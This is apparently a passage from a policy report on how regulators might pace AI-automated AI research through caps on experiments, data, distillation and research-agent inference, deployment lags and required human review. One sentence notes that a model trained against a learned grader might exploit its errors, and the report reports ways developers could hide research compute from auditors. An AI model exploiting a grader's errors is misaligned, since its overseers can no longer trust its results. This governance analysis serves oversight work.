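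Two other findings suggest how agents could get more from the same amount of experiment compute. When the Researcher was Opus 5.0 and had to keep thinking between experiments, its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the confidence interval includes no gain. That thinking doesn't count as experiment compute. Models are also getting better at predicting results, and a developer can skip an experiment if it already knows the result. Across 1,173 past experiments, the best models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction.

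### Do discoveries need large runs?

Some of the most important discoveries in AI came from small training runs. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017 and trained their largest version on eight chips in three and a half days. A cap on experiment size would have had to be extremely strict to prevent that run.

Small runs can also mislead developers. In 2020 OpenAI researchers concluded, mostly from small models, that developers with more compute should spend most of it on making models larger. Two years later, DeepMind trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. By then, developers had trained several very large models on too little text.

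Suppose one new method saves 30% of the compute in small runs but nothing in large ones, while another saves 10% in small runs and 60% in large ones. A developer that can do only small runs will pick the first method. It could train at several small sizes to see how the savings change, but that works only if the trend continues at larger sizes. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas, quoted in the news site Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says companies with plenty of compute do many experiments before a large pretraining run because they want to be sure of the algorithm before they commit.

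Statistical evidence on whether the benefits of algorithmic improvements depend on scale is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that show faster progress for the largest models than for small ones, which suggests that the best improvements help mainly at large scale. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models by Whitfill and colleagues fits the opposite view better. The two families use different algorithms, but once the researchers allowed for each family's starting level on each benchmark, a single slope for how time horizon rises with training compute explained about 91% of the remaining variation. If one family's algorithms had worked much better at large scale, the slopes should have differed. But the two families are closely related, so this is only weak evidence against scale dependence.

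Finding an idea is probably a different problem from finding out whether it works at scale. The transformer suggests that people can find ideas with very little compute, and the mistake about training text suggests that finding out whether they work at scale sometimes takes much more. If so, a cap on the size of individual experiments would leave developers with plenty of ideas but make it harder to choose between them. TasteVal can't show how much harder, because all its tasks fit on one chip.

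### Stored-up software progress

If a regulator delays large training runs but lets experiments continue, developers may keep finding better algorithms that they aren't yet allowed to use at full scale. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls this a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause a sudden burst of progress once the regulator approves new runs.

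To estimate how large the burst would be, suppose that the compute used in training runs normally grows fivefold each year and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, so effective training compute grows 17.5-fold. A regulator then bans any increase in the size of training runs for a year and forbids developers to use new algorithms in them. Afterward, developers train one model with everything they have accumulated, and growth returns to its old rate.

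| What continues during the ban | Gain waiting at the end | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and experiments | 17.5-fold | None |
| Experiments only | 3.5-fold | 6.7 months |
| Chip purchases only | 5-fold | 5.3 months |
| Neither | None | 12 months |

The last column excludes the time needed to train the new model. In this calculation, banning only large runs causes no lasting delay, but stopping experiments as well preserves about five months of the delay. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, treats the same uncertainty as central to the debate: whether a developer that resumes larger runs catches up with its old trend or continues from where it stopped.

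The first row assumes that software progress would continue at full speed during the ban. This is doubtful, because researchers couldn't test their ideas in large runs and would be working with last year's agents. If algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.9 instead of 3.5, about 2.6 months of the delay would last. However, the chips that developers had set aside for large runs would be free for experiments.

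Developers might also use some of the new algorithms before the ban ended. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's proposal would store up somewhat less progress than a cap on general capabilities, because developers could keep improving their models after pretraining. The later burst of progress would be smaller, but only because the limit would hold back less progress while it was in force.

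Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models a related case with no ban, in which each new AI system takes time to train. Algorithms in this model become twice as efficient every month, so they improve roughly tenfold during a 100-day run. Having to retrain makes the acceleration take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and twice as long if it lasts 30. Training delays therefore slow progress considerably in the model but don't stop it, because each new run uses the accumulated improvements.

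OpenAI's recent history somewhat resembles a real case of this. Mowshowitz reads the company's loss data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. The loss then began to fall quickly. A backlog of unused ideas could explain the drop, but so could more compute or help from AI agents. OpenAI was also free to train larger models in the meantime, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

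Lifland also worries about theft, because a rival who steals an algorithm can use it at once, while chips stay where they are. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures offer limited reassurance. Both companies could learn from the leaders' published work and the behavior of the leaders' models, yet Epoch AI observes that they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. But stealing a tested method outright would presumably save them more.

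Delaying training runs can still be useful. Even if developers caught up completely, the world would have had an extra year before the stronger models arrived. Larsen and colleagues argue that the stored-up progress makes a delay harmful on balance only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time is worth. They add that almost every way of slowing AI leaves some room to speed up again later. For example, a company that moves chips from research to serving customers can move them back.

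A regulator could also avoid releasing the stored-up progress all at once by lowering the limit on training operations each year. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, lowering the limit at the same rate, from 10^26 to about 2.9 × 10^25 after the first year, would hold effective training compute steady even with developers using their new algorithms immediately. But the regulator would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and published estimates vary widely. If the highest estimate, 10-fold a year, were right, a limit falling 3.5-fold a year would still let effective training compute nearly triple each year.

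## Data: what can be counted and what can be copied

The number of operations in a training run depends partly on how many tokens the model trains on, so a regulator could try capping tokens instead of operations. Developers already count tokens, and some data is expensive. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) lists data among the things governments might regulate if limits on compute stop working. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) would put data at the center of regulation now, because a small model with the right data can perform as well as a larger one. But if a little good data can improve a model as much as a lot of ordinary data, a token count is a poor guide to the model's capabilities.

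### What models train on

| Kind of data | Who holds it | Unit | Is it scarce in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who has copied the web | Tokens | Increasingly, for the largest models |
| Licensed and expert-written material | Publishers, businesses, data vendors | Tokens or paid hours | Yes, if it has to be good |
| Users' interactions | The company that runs the product | Conversations or tokens | Mainly for companies with few users |
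| Practice environments | Vendors, software companies, developers | Tasks | Yes, if they have to be good |
| Model output | Whoever runs the model | Tokens | No, but checking it can be slow |

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and projected that developers would use it all up between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock. According to Semafor, the amount of data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year at the time, while the amount used in training was growing by 200%. A developer that starts with 20 trillion tokens and triples its dataset every year would reach 300 trillion in about two and a half years. A tenfold error in the estimated stock would move that date by only about two years.

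OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* points to private business records and people's conversations with chatbots as other remaining sources. Many businesses now connect their records to AI products, but that doesn't necessarily give the developer permission to train on them.

Much of the recent demand is for practice environments, which developers use for reinforcement learning. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as building a table of revenue by region and a grader that automatically checks the result. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of imitation websites at about $20,000 each. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry in early 2026, heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Tasks mostly cost between $200 and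 $2,000 each.

Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. If spent entirely on tasks, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on one task takes about $2,400 of compute, so training on all of them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion. A developer without enough compute couldn't train on all the tasks it had bought.

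A count of tasks would also be a poor unit. Developers can pad it with badly made environments, which one interviewee said were common. Even good tasks that taught this year's model a great deal might be nearly useless for the next one, because a model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes. One interviewee suggested discarding tasks once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

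### Why a data cap becomes a compute cap

Data is harder to police than chips because people can copy it and, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds, increasingly synthesize it. Twenty trillion tokens of plain English text take up about 80 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives. An inspector who found the drives would still have to work out what they contained, and a developer could have relabeled the files or used a model to reword them.

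Environments are also easy to copy. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so buyers of exclusive environments seem to be paying mostly for the seller's promise not to sell them to anyone else.

Suppose a regulator did manage to hold a developer to the data it already had. The developer could use a model to write more. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 200 billion parameters could write 20 trillion tokens with 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 8 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the compute needed to train the same model on them. If only one token in ten were worth keeping, the cost would rise to 8 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the training run. (In chip-hours it would be higher still, since chips are less efficient at generating text than at training.)

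The data cap would still slow this developer, but only by making it spend compute on writing and filtering. The developer would also need a way to tell good output from bad. With an environment, a model can attempt each task many times, the grader can pick out the successes, and the developer can train another model on them. Barber and Denain's interviewees described this use of environments, so a cap on purchased text would miss a large source of new data unless it also covered environments.

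*The Conscience Fallacy* nevertheless argues that governments should decide what data developers may accumulate and train on, since large training runs can be detected by the compute they use. An inspector would first find the run and then ask what data it used.

### Keeping dangerous datasets out

Restricting data makes more sense as a way to keep particular material out of training than as a way to slow AI progress in general. For example, IFP recommends trials of tiered access to the small subsets of pathogen data that are most likely to enable misuse. The organization that holds such data can check who wants it and log every download, but this works much better before copies have spread. Once they have, an auditor has to find out whether a particular model was trained on them.

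The standard way to test whether a model was trained on a document is membership inference. Training on a document usually makes a model slightly better at predicting its text. An auditor therefore compares how well the model predicts the document with how well a reference model does, using a reference model that is as similar as possible but was not trained on the document.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested this under unusually favorable conditions. They reran a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin flip. The original model had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so it was an almost perfect reference.

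The main test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had trained on once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents. If an auditor checked 1,000 documents, ten of which the model had trained on, the test would raise about ten false alarms and probably miss all ten training documents. A refined version with a separate threshold for each type of document caught 31%, but that is still a weak basis for an accusation.

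Training on a whole collection is far easier to detect than training on an individual paper. With thirteen matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection and a 5% risk of a false alarm. It also detected most individual papers once the model had trained on them four to eight times. Later training to make the model a better assistant left 89% of the average effect intact.

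An auditor of a commercial model would have a worse reference model. If the auditor had only the published version from before the training stage, the test would need 87 pairs instead of 13. A rerun with the data in a different order would reduce that to 14, but somebody would have to pay for it and the developer would have to share its training recipe. The auditor would also need the matched documents as a control group. In the experiment, the model got better at predicting scientific papers that nobody had inserted, because it had trained on similar ones. Without the controls, an auditor could easily have mistaken that improvement for proof that the papers were in the training data.

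A developer can also sabotage the test. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding material to training data can make existing tests perform well below random guessing, and that a test's accuracy trades off against its resistance to this kind of tampering.

If a developer is willing to cooperate, keeping records during training is more promising than testing the model afterward. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records two things at every training step: a cryptographic hash of the data, which is a short code that changes if the data changes, and a fingerprint of the model's parameters. The system links these records in a signed chain, and a verifier replays a random sample of steps to check that they produce the recorded results. With the system running, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19%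 longer.

A verifier with access to the training data can use these records to check either that a document was included or that it was left out. But a hash identifies only exact text, so the verifier would still have to search the data for paraphrases. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program, which is hard to guarantee when the program runs on the developer's own machines. If another model wrote some of the data, the verifier would need that model's records too.

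### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from the compute that someone else used for training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

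The alleged scale of distillation has since grown. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later accusation against operators linked to Alibaba brought the alleged total to at least 44.8 million, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, that would be about 90 billion tokens, less than half a percent of a 20-trillion-token training set. A cap on total training tokens would barely affect distillation on this scale.

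People disagree about how much unauthorized distillation matters. IFP puts the US lead over China at about eight months and cites an industry estimate that countering distillation could add another seven. That estimate deserves some skepticism, since the companies whose models are being copied have an obvious interest in the answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and said that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate these causes.

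Distillation matters for pacing mostly because it can help followers catch up while a leader holds back. Copying answers can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, so a ban on distillation wouldn't slow the leader much, but it could slow rivals that are catching up. Chip limits also help because, according to IFP, a student model gains less from distillation the smaller it is relative to its teacher.

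The company that runs the teacher model can look for distillation in its own logs, but the traffic may look ordinary. The alleged Alibaba campaign used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days and averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Some customers also connect through intermediaries that hide where requests come from.

An auditor can test the suspected student instead. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compared how well a model predicted the answers of several possible teachers with how well an earlier version did. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 models the researchers had distilled and for seven public models with a known teacher. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to produce a detectable signal.

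The method failed completely on the public models when Rawat and colleagues used only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning. This is a serious limitation because many commercial models hide their full reasoning. Deciding whether any distillation had happened was also harder than choosing among suspects. When the researchers set the detection threshold without examples from the teacher in question, accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

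In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) found a result much like the one for documents. Single answers barely separated distilled models from independent ones, but 500 answers together separated them perfectly. Paraphrasing the teacher's output weakened the signal but didn't defeat the test. However, the auditor needed logs of the queries the student's developer had made, and had to train dozens of comparison models the same way as the suspect model.

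The owner of a teacher model can make distillation easier to detect by marking the model's output in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) adjusts the teacher's choice of tokens so that a student model picks up a detectable pattern, with little loss of quality. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out that such marks can't protect answers collected before the owner started marking output.

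### Training on customers' conversations

A developer could respond to limits on purchased data by training on its customers' conversations, which it already has. Larsen and Dean's proposed compute log would record whether the output of a customer's request feeds into training.

An auditor could check that field by planting conversations. The auditor would write matched pairs, submit one conversation from each pair, chosen at random, through ordinary customer accounts, and later test whether the next model predicts the submitted conversations better than the withheld ones. If the results from OLMo carried over, 14 pairs might be enough with a retrained reference model, or 87 with an earlier checkpoint.

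In practice the auditor would need many more pairs, because developers choose which conversations to use. If a developer trained on a tenth of them, the average effect would shrink tenfold and the test would need about a hundred times as many pairs, or between 1,400 and 8,700. An AI system could write that many cheaply. But the developer would have to let the auditor see the probabilities its model assigns to each token, and rewording the conversations before training would probably weaken the evidence.

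### When answers are expensive to check

Software can grade a coding task in seconds, but many useful answers are much slower to check. IFP says that a shortage of data might limit progress, or that gains in fields with checkable answers might not carry over to messier ones. If so, a regulator might be able to meter the checking instead of the data.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to design battery electrolytes, and the only reliable grader is a laboratory that can test 1,000 designs a week. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts at each task. Making 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would require 64,000 tests, which would take the lab 64 weeks.

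Laboratory tests would make a fairly good meter in such a field because they need equipment, materials and staff that an inspector can see. A developer could copy existing results as easily as any other data, but not the capacity to produce new ones. The developer could train a second model to predict test results and use it to grade the first, which would again replace data with compute. The grader would be only as good as its predictions, and the first model might learn to exploit its errors.

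In fields such as law or management, the equivalent meter would be hours of expert grading. A regulator could count these hours from vendors' invoices, but not once developers hire the experts themselves, which Barber and Denain report is happening more often. Paid hours can also overstate how much work the experts do, because some contractors may let an AI system do it. One founder said finding experts was easier than managing them and controlling quality, so a cap on hours might simply encourage developers to manage them better.

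Metering expert grading or laboratory tests would do little to control the pace of automated AI research. Choosing a promising research direction takes judgment, which expert graders might help a model learn, but the final test of an idea about training is usually a training run, which requires chips rather than a laboratory. Capping laboratory tests would therefore slow AI in medicine and materials science but have little effect on recursive self-improvement.

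## Inference budgets for research agents

Every hour that a research agent works takes chip time, whereas a developer can copy data for almost nothing. A limit on inference for research therefore works like a hiring limit. A company or regulator could set this inference budget in tokens, dollars, chip-hours or agents' working hours, and each unit measures the developer's research labor differently.

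### From chips to a workforce

An agent works by reading and writing tokens. It reads instructions, files and results, and writes reasoning, code and commands. The number of agents a developer can run depends on how many tokens its chips produce and how fast each agent works. For the hypothetical developer with a million H100-equivalents, assume that:

- agents get 10% of the compute for capabilities research, which is 66,000 H100-equivalents running constantly
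- each H100-equivalent writes 100 tokens a second, after allowing for the time it spends reading
- an agent writes 50 tokens a second on average, including pauses
- the human research staff is 2,000 people, who each work eight hours a day.

Each chip then supports two agents, so 132,000 agents work at once. Together they work about 3.17 million hours a day, which equals 396,000 eight-hour workdays, or 198 for every day of human work.

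The number of tokens per chip is the shakiest assumption. It implies that each agent needs half a chip, which costs $0.75 to $1.50 an hour at Epoch AI's estimate of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the agents that beat two human researchers on a safety problem used roughly $18,000 of compute over 800 hours, or $22.50 an hour. Some of that money may have paid for experiments. But if all of it went on running the agents, at $2.25 per chip-hour, each agent needed ten chips. The hypothetical developer could then run only 6,600 agents, which would supply about ten days of work for every human day.

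A day of an agent's work may also be worth much less than a day of a researcher's. If it is worth a tenth as much, the agents add the equivalent of about 20 research staffs under the original assumptions, but only one under the pessimistic ones. The larger workforce would also have trouble dividing up the work. If results grow with the square root of effort, 21 times the labor produces about 4.6 times the results.

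The developer can run fewer agents at once on the same chips, which can make each agent faster but usually reduces the total number of tokens generated. This can be worthwhile when the steps of a project have to happen in order, so a fall in token use doesn't always mean that less research is getting done.

### What developers spend now

The best public figures come from OpenAI, which values its researchers' agent use at the prices it charges customers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026. The March figure below is from Tunguz, an investor, and the September figures are calculated from the growth rates that EconoTimes reports.

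| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | – |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | About $1,480 | About $11,200 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

A thousand researchers who each used the median amount would use $2.4 million a day, or $600 million over 250 working days. The total for a thousand of OpenAI's researchers would be higher because the heaviest users raise the average. The top tenth used at least $23,000 each a day and the next 40% at least $2,400, so the average was at least $3,260 even if everyone else used nothing. At that average, a thousand researchers would use at least $815 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

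The August figures also give a rough price for an agent's time. By the same reasoning, average use was at least $940 a day. OpenAI logged 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work per human workday, so an hour of agent work cost at least $38.

The recent growth rate that Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* can't last long. Six more doublings would take the $815 million past $50 billion, about what OpenAI has committed to all compute for 2026. Total compute budgets are growing far more slowly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's is tripling each year and reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July through September 2026.

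Research labor has almost certainly grown much less than spending. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's caution that the increase in spending may partly reflect more expensive models and changes in the software around them. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. If agents multiply everybody's output equally, that answer implies a multiplier of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. In March, Anthropic's staff estimated that agents made them four times as productive. By the same reasoning, a team with that multiplier should be willing to give up 75% of its headcount.

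### Choosing a unit

A cap changes how a developer uses its agents, and the change depends on the unit:

| Unit | Source of the count | Easiest way to get more from a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Model servers | Use the most capable model for everything |
| Dollars at list prices | Tokens multiplied by published prices | Lower the prices |
| Chip-hours | Records of which jobs ran on which chips | Use smaller models and more efficient software |
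| Agent-hours | Start and end times of agents' sessions | Use faster agents |

Tokens are easy to count, but agents read far more of them than they write. *State of AI 2026*, from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, describes agents that re-read their own work dozens or even hundreds of times during a task. Suppose an agent calls its model 200 times, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 500 each time. In total, it reads 10 million tokens and writes 100,000. Servers can avoid much of the work of re-reading, so a count of all tokens would greatly exaggerate the cost of running this agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues avoid most of this problem in *The Shift to Agentic AI* by counting output tokens when they compare OpenAI's employees.

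Measuring inference in dollars puts expensive and cheap models on one scale, but the developer sets the prices. OpenAI could halve its researchers' measured use by halving what it charges customers, even if they kept running the same agents. A model that a company never sells has no list price.

Agent-hours come closest to the way people think about labor. But an agent that spends three hours waiting for an experiment may log the same time as one that spends them writing code. A developer could also make its agents twice as fast and get twice the work from the same number of hours.

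Chip-hours are probably the best unit for a cap, since an inspector can compare them with the number of chips the developer owns. For agents, the conversion between chip types should give weight to memory bandwidth, because generating tokens depends heavily on it. Agent-hours would be useful as a second figure, to show how much labor the chips supply.

### Why a fixed budget keeps loosening

Estimates of how fast inference gets cheaper differ widely. OpenAI has called 40-fold a year a reasonable estimate of how fast the cost of a given level of intelligence fell in the years before 2026. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year, though the fall was uneven across tasks. For a budget of $2,400 a day to keep buying the same amount of work of a given difficulty, a regulator would have to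 cut it to about $720 after a year at the slower rate, or to $60 at the faster one.

A budget in chip-hours loosens more slowly than one in dollars because price cuts from competition don't add chip-hours to it. If it is measured in H100-equivalent hours, most improvements in chips don't loosen it either. But smaller models and better software still let each chip support more agents.

A token budget becomes less restrictive as agents improve, but not as inference gets cheaper. EconoTimes reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled for two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. If each attempt used as many tokens in October as in March, the agents could complete twice as many of the shorter tasks or 2.7 times as many of the longer ones on the same budget. To keep the number of completed tasks constant,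 a regulator would have had to cut the budget over those seven months by 50% for the shorter tasks or 63% for the longer ones.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not account for all of the rise. The success rate on any one kind of task also can't exceed 100%, but by the time agents reach that on four-hour tasks, they will presumably be finishing week-long ones, and the inference budget will again have become less of a constraint.

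A regulator could in principle reset the budget every few months, using tests that show how much human work a million tokens replaces, but good tests are scarce. METR points out that most benchmarks of AI research include no human baseline, or only what people achieved in 8 or 40 hours. The test problems also often differ from those at the frontier, so an agent might do well on them without being able to improve a leading developer's heavily optimized methods. A regulator who reset the budget using these scores could overestimate how much research labor the developer had gained.

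### Separating research from other work

Developers already have most of the records they would need. For internal use, the compute log that Larsen and Dean propose would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and any research jobs the agent started. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research and development that AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

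OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all of its agent use, because the tools change so quickly. It also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. So "$2,400 per researcher" doesn't quite represent the budget of a scientist with a team of agents.

Lawyers, recruiters and support staff use the same agents as researchers. OpenAI reports how much the median user's output tokens grew in each department from November 2025 to June 2026:

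| Department | Growth in median use |
|---|---|
| Research | 56-fold |
| Customer support | 32-fold |
| Engineering | 27-fold |
| Legal | 13-fold |

A count for the whole company would therefore have risen steeply even if research use had stayed flat. Sorting use by department would only partly fix this, because an engineer's agent might repair a billing page in the morning and speed up the software that runs the company's models in the afternoon. Faster software helps customers, but it also lets the same chips support more research agents. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities compute, even if it has other benefits. This rule closes the obvious loophole but leaves an auditor with many borderline cases.

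In many cases, the list of jobs an agent started would show whether it was doing research. An agent that launches training experiments is doing research, whatever its account is called. But an agent that reads papers and suggests ideas doesn't launch any jobs, and a person can pass its suggestions to somebody else. To catch this, an auditor would have to read transcripts, probably with the help of another AI system, and the developer might not have kept them all.

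Reinforcement learning offers another way to hide research inference. A model runs inference when it attempts practice tasks during training, and Larsen and Dean count these attempts as internal inference. An inference budget for research agents would have to exclude them, or training would use up the budget. But a developer could then give its agents a real research problem, label it a practice task and keep the answers.

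Research agents can also use the chips that serve customers when those chips are idle. Suppose a fifth of the hypothetical developer's chips serve customers, and half of these are idle for eight hours each night. That leaves 800,000 chip-hours a day, about half as much as the agents' whole budget. The developer could run agents on these chips without moving any hardware, and an outside observer would see only that the data center was busy at night.

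### Renting agents from someone else

A developer that has used up its inference budget can buy more agent time from another company. At $38 an hour each, 1,000 agents working around the clock would cost about $900,000 a day and supply 3,000 eight-hour days of work, more than the hypothetical developer's entire human staff does in a day. None of this work would appear in the developer's own chip records.

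A purchase like this might not stand out because so much inference is for sale. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Over the same period, the share of tokens sent by accounts that run agents rose from 19% to 79%.

Concern about secrecy may deter leading developers from renting outside agents more than cost does. Agents can't improve a training method without seeing it, and the company that rents them out might then see it too. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers, so it seems unlikely to send the same material to a competitor's servers. But a developer could rent chips through an intermediary and run an openly available model on them, or use outside agents only for work that reveals little, such as building test sets.

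Models that run on ordinary computers are even harder to track. According to Epoch AI, the best AI performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. While abilities improve this fast, last year's agents are poor substitutes for this year's, but they could still write routine code and monitor training runs.

The financial accounts offer some protection, since an auditor can check them for large payments to model providers and cloud companies. A regulator could also require those companies to report their biggest customers. Agents' work is harder to detect when a contractor sells finished code or data, because the invoice needn't mention that agents produced it. Larsen and Dean worry most about two forms of evasion, outside compute and the misclassification of capabilities work, partly because neither requires anyone to lie outright.

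### When a separate budget adds something

If a regulator already caps all the compute used for research, a developer that runs more agents has to run fewer experiments. A separate inference budget matters only if the developer would otherwise give agents more compute than that budget allows.

Suppose that AI does all the research, that labor and experiments start with equal weight, and that agents may use at most 10% of research compute. The table uses the production function from earlier to compare the developer's pace with what it could reach under the same total cap if it divided its compute freely:

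| Elasticity of substitution | Slowdown with today's agents | Slowdown when agents are 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 8% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 83% |

At an elasticity of 0.71, the developer would move compute to experiments anyway as its agents improved, so the budget would have little effect. At an elasticity of 2, the developer would want to give nearly all its compute to agents, and the budget would constrain it more as they improved. Because the true elasticity is uncertain, a regulator adopting such a budget today couldn't know whether it would matter in two years.

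Even the steady 40% in the middle row is a one-time loss. With an elasticity of 1, agents that are 2.8 times as efficient make up for it. If their efficiency improved as fast as prices have fallen, reaching that level would take about ten months at the slower rate above and a little over three months at the faster one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to prefer a cap on total research compute. Better agents produce more ideas worth testing, so a developer that gains AI labor has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments too. After accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself, while METR guessed about 80%. The calculation assumes software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, though Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on that equation. If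 the argument is right, a limit on agents alone would miss much of the growth, while a limit on all research compute would also cover the experiments.

A separate budget makes more sense if the aim is to ensure that people can still follow the research. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff can't check code as quickly as its models write it. If each of the hypothetical developer's 2,000 researchers could properly review 20 hours of agents' work a day, together they could review 40,000 hours, or 1.3% of the 3.17 million hours in the original example. A budget in agent-hours could keep the amount of work close to what people can check. A cap on total compute could not, because the developer could still run more agents and fewer experiments.

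## Limits on which models may do research, and required human review

An inference budget limits how much work agents do, but a better model gets more research out of the same budget. A regulator could instead restrict which models may do research. Under a deployment lag, a developer must wait a set time after finishing a model before using it for capabilities research. Under a capability freeze, no model above a set capability level may do research. A required human step allows any model, but people must do or approve part of the work before it can continue.

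### How each rule slows the cycle

Suppose the hypothetical developer has fully automated its research, and each new model lets it work 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did. Each new model requires the same amount of research, which would take 120 days at the speed of the model in use on day 0. The table shows the day the developer finishes each later model. The lags apply only to models finished after day 0, and nine months counts as 270 days. The freeze keeps research at its day 0 speed. For comparison, the last column shows the result of halving research compute, which halves the pace once AI does all the work.

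| New model | No rule | 14-day lag | 90-day lag | 9-month lag | Freeze | Half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Second | 200 | 205 | 230 | 240 | 240 | 400 |
| Third | 253 | 263 | 310 | 360 | 360 | 507 |
| Fourth | 289 | 303 | 367 | 450 | 480 | 578 |
| Fifth | 313 | 331 | 413 | 523 | 600 | 625 |
| Sixth | 328 | 352 | 449 | 577 | 720 | 657 |

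During a 14-day lag, the developer keeps working with its previous model, at two thirds of the speed the new one would allow. Each lag therefore adds a third of 14 days, or 4.7 days, of delay, and the total reaches 23 days by the sixth model. A lag of L days adds L × (1 − 1/g) days of delay per model, where g is the speed-up from each new model. This formula holds only while the lag is shorter than the gap between models. Under the 90-day lag, the gap soon becomes shorter than the lag, and the developer has to build its fourth model using only its first and second. The nine-month lag has the same effect as the freeze until day 390, when the first new model becomes available for research.

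The compute cap is the only rule in the table that delays the first model. But it doesn't stop research from accelerating, so by the sixth model the freeze has caused a longer delay.

The speed-up of 1.5 per model is invented, and the last rows of the table show unrealistically fast progress, because training runs take weeks. If a shortage of experiments holds research back, better agents speed it up less, so lags delay it less. With a speed-up of 1.2 per model, a 14-day lag would delay research by only 2.3 days each time.

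A required human step can slow progress more than a lag of the same length if research has to wait for it. If people needed 30 days to review the plan for each training run, and nothing else happened in the meantime, the sixth model would arrive on day 508, later than under the 90-day lag. New models would also arrive at least 30 days apart, however fast the agents became. Agents would probably keep working on other ideas during the review, so the delay would be smaller.

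### Fourteen days, sixty to ninety days, nine months

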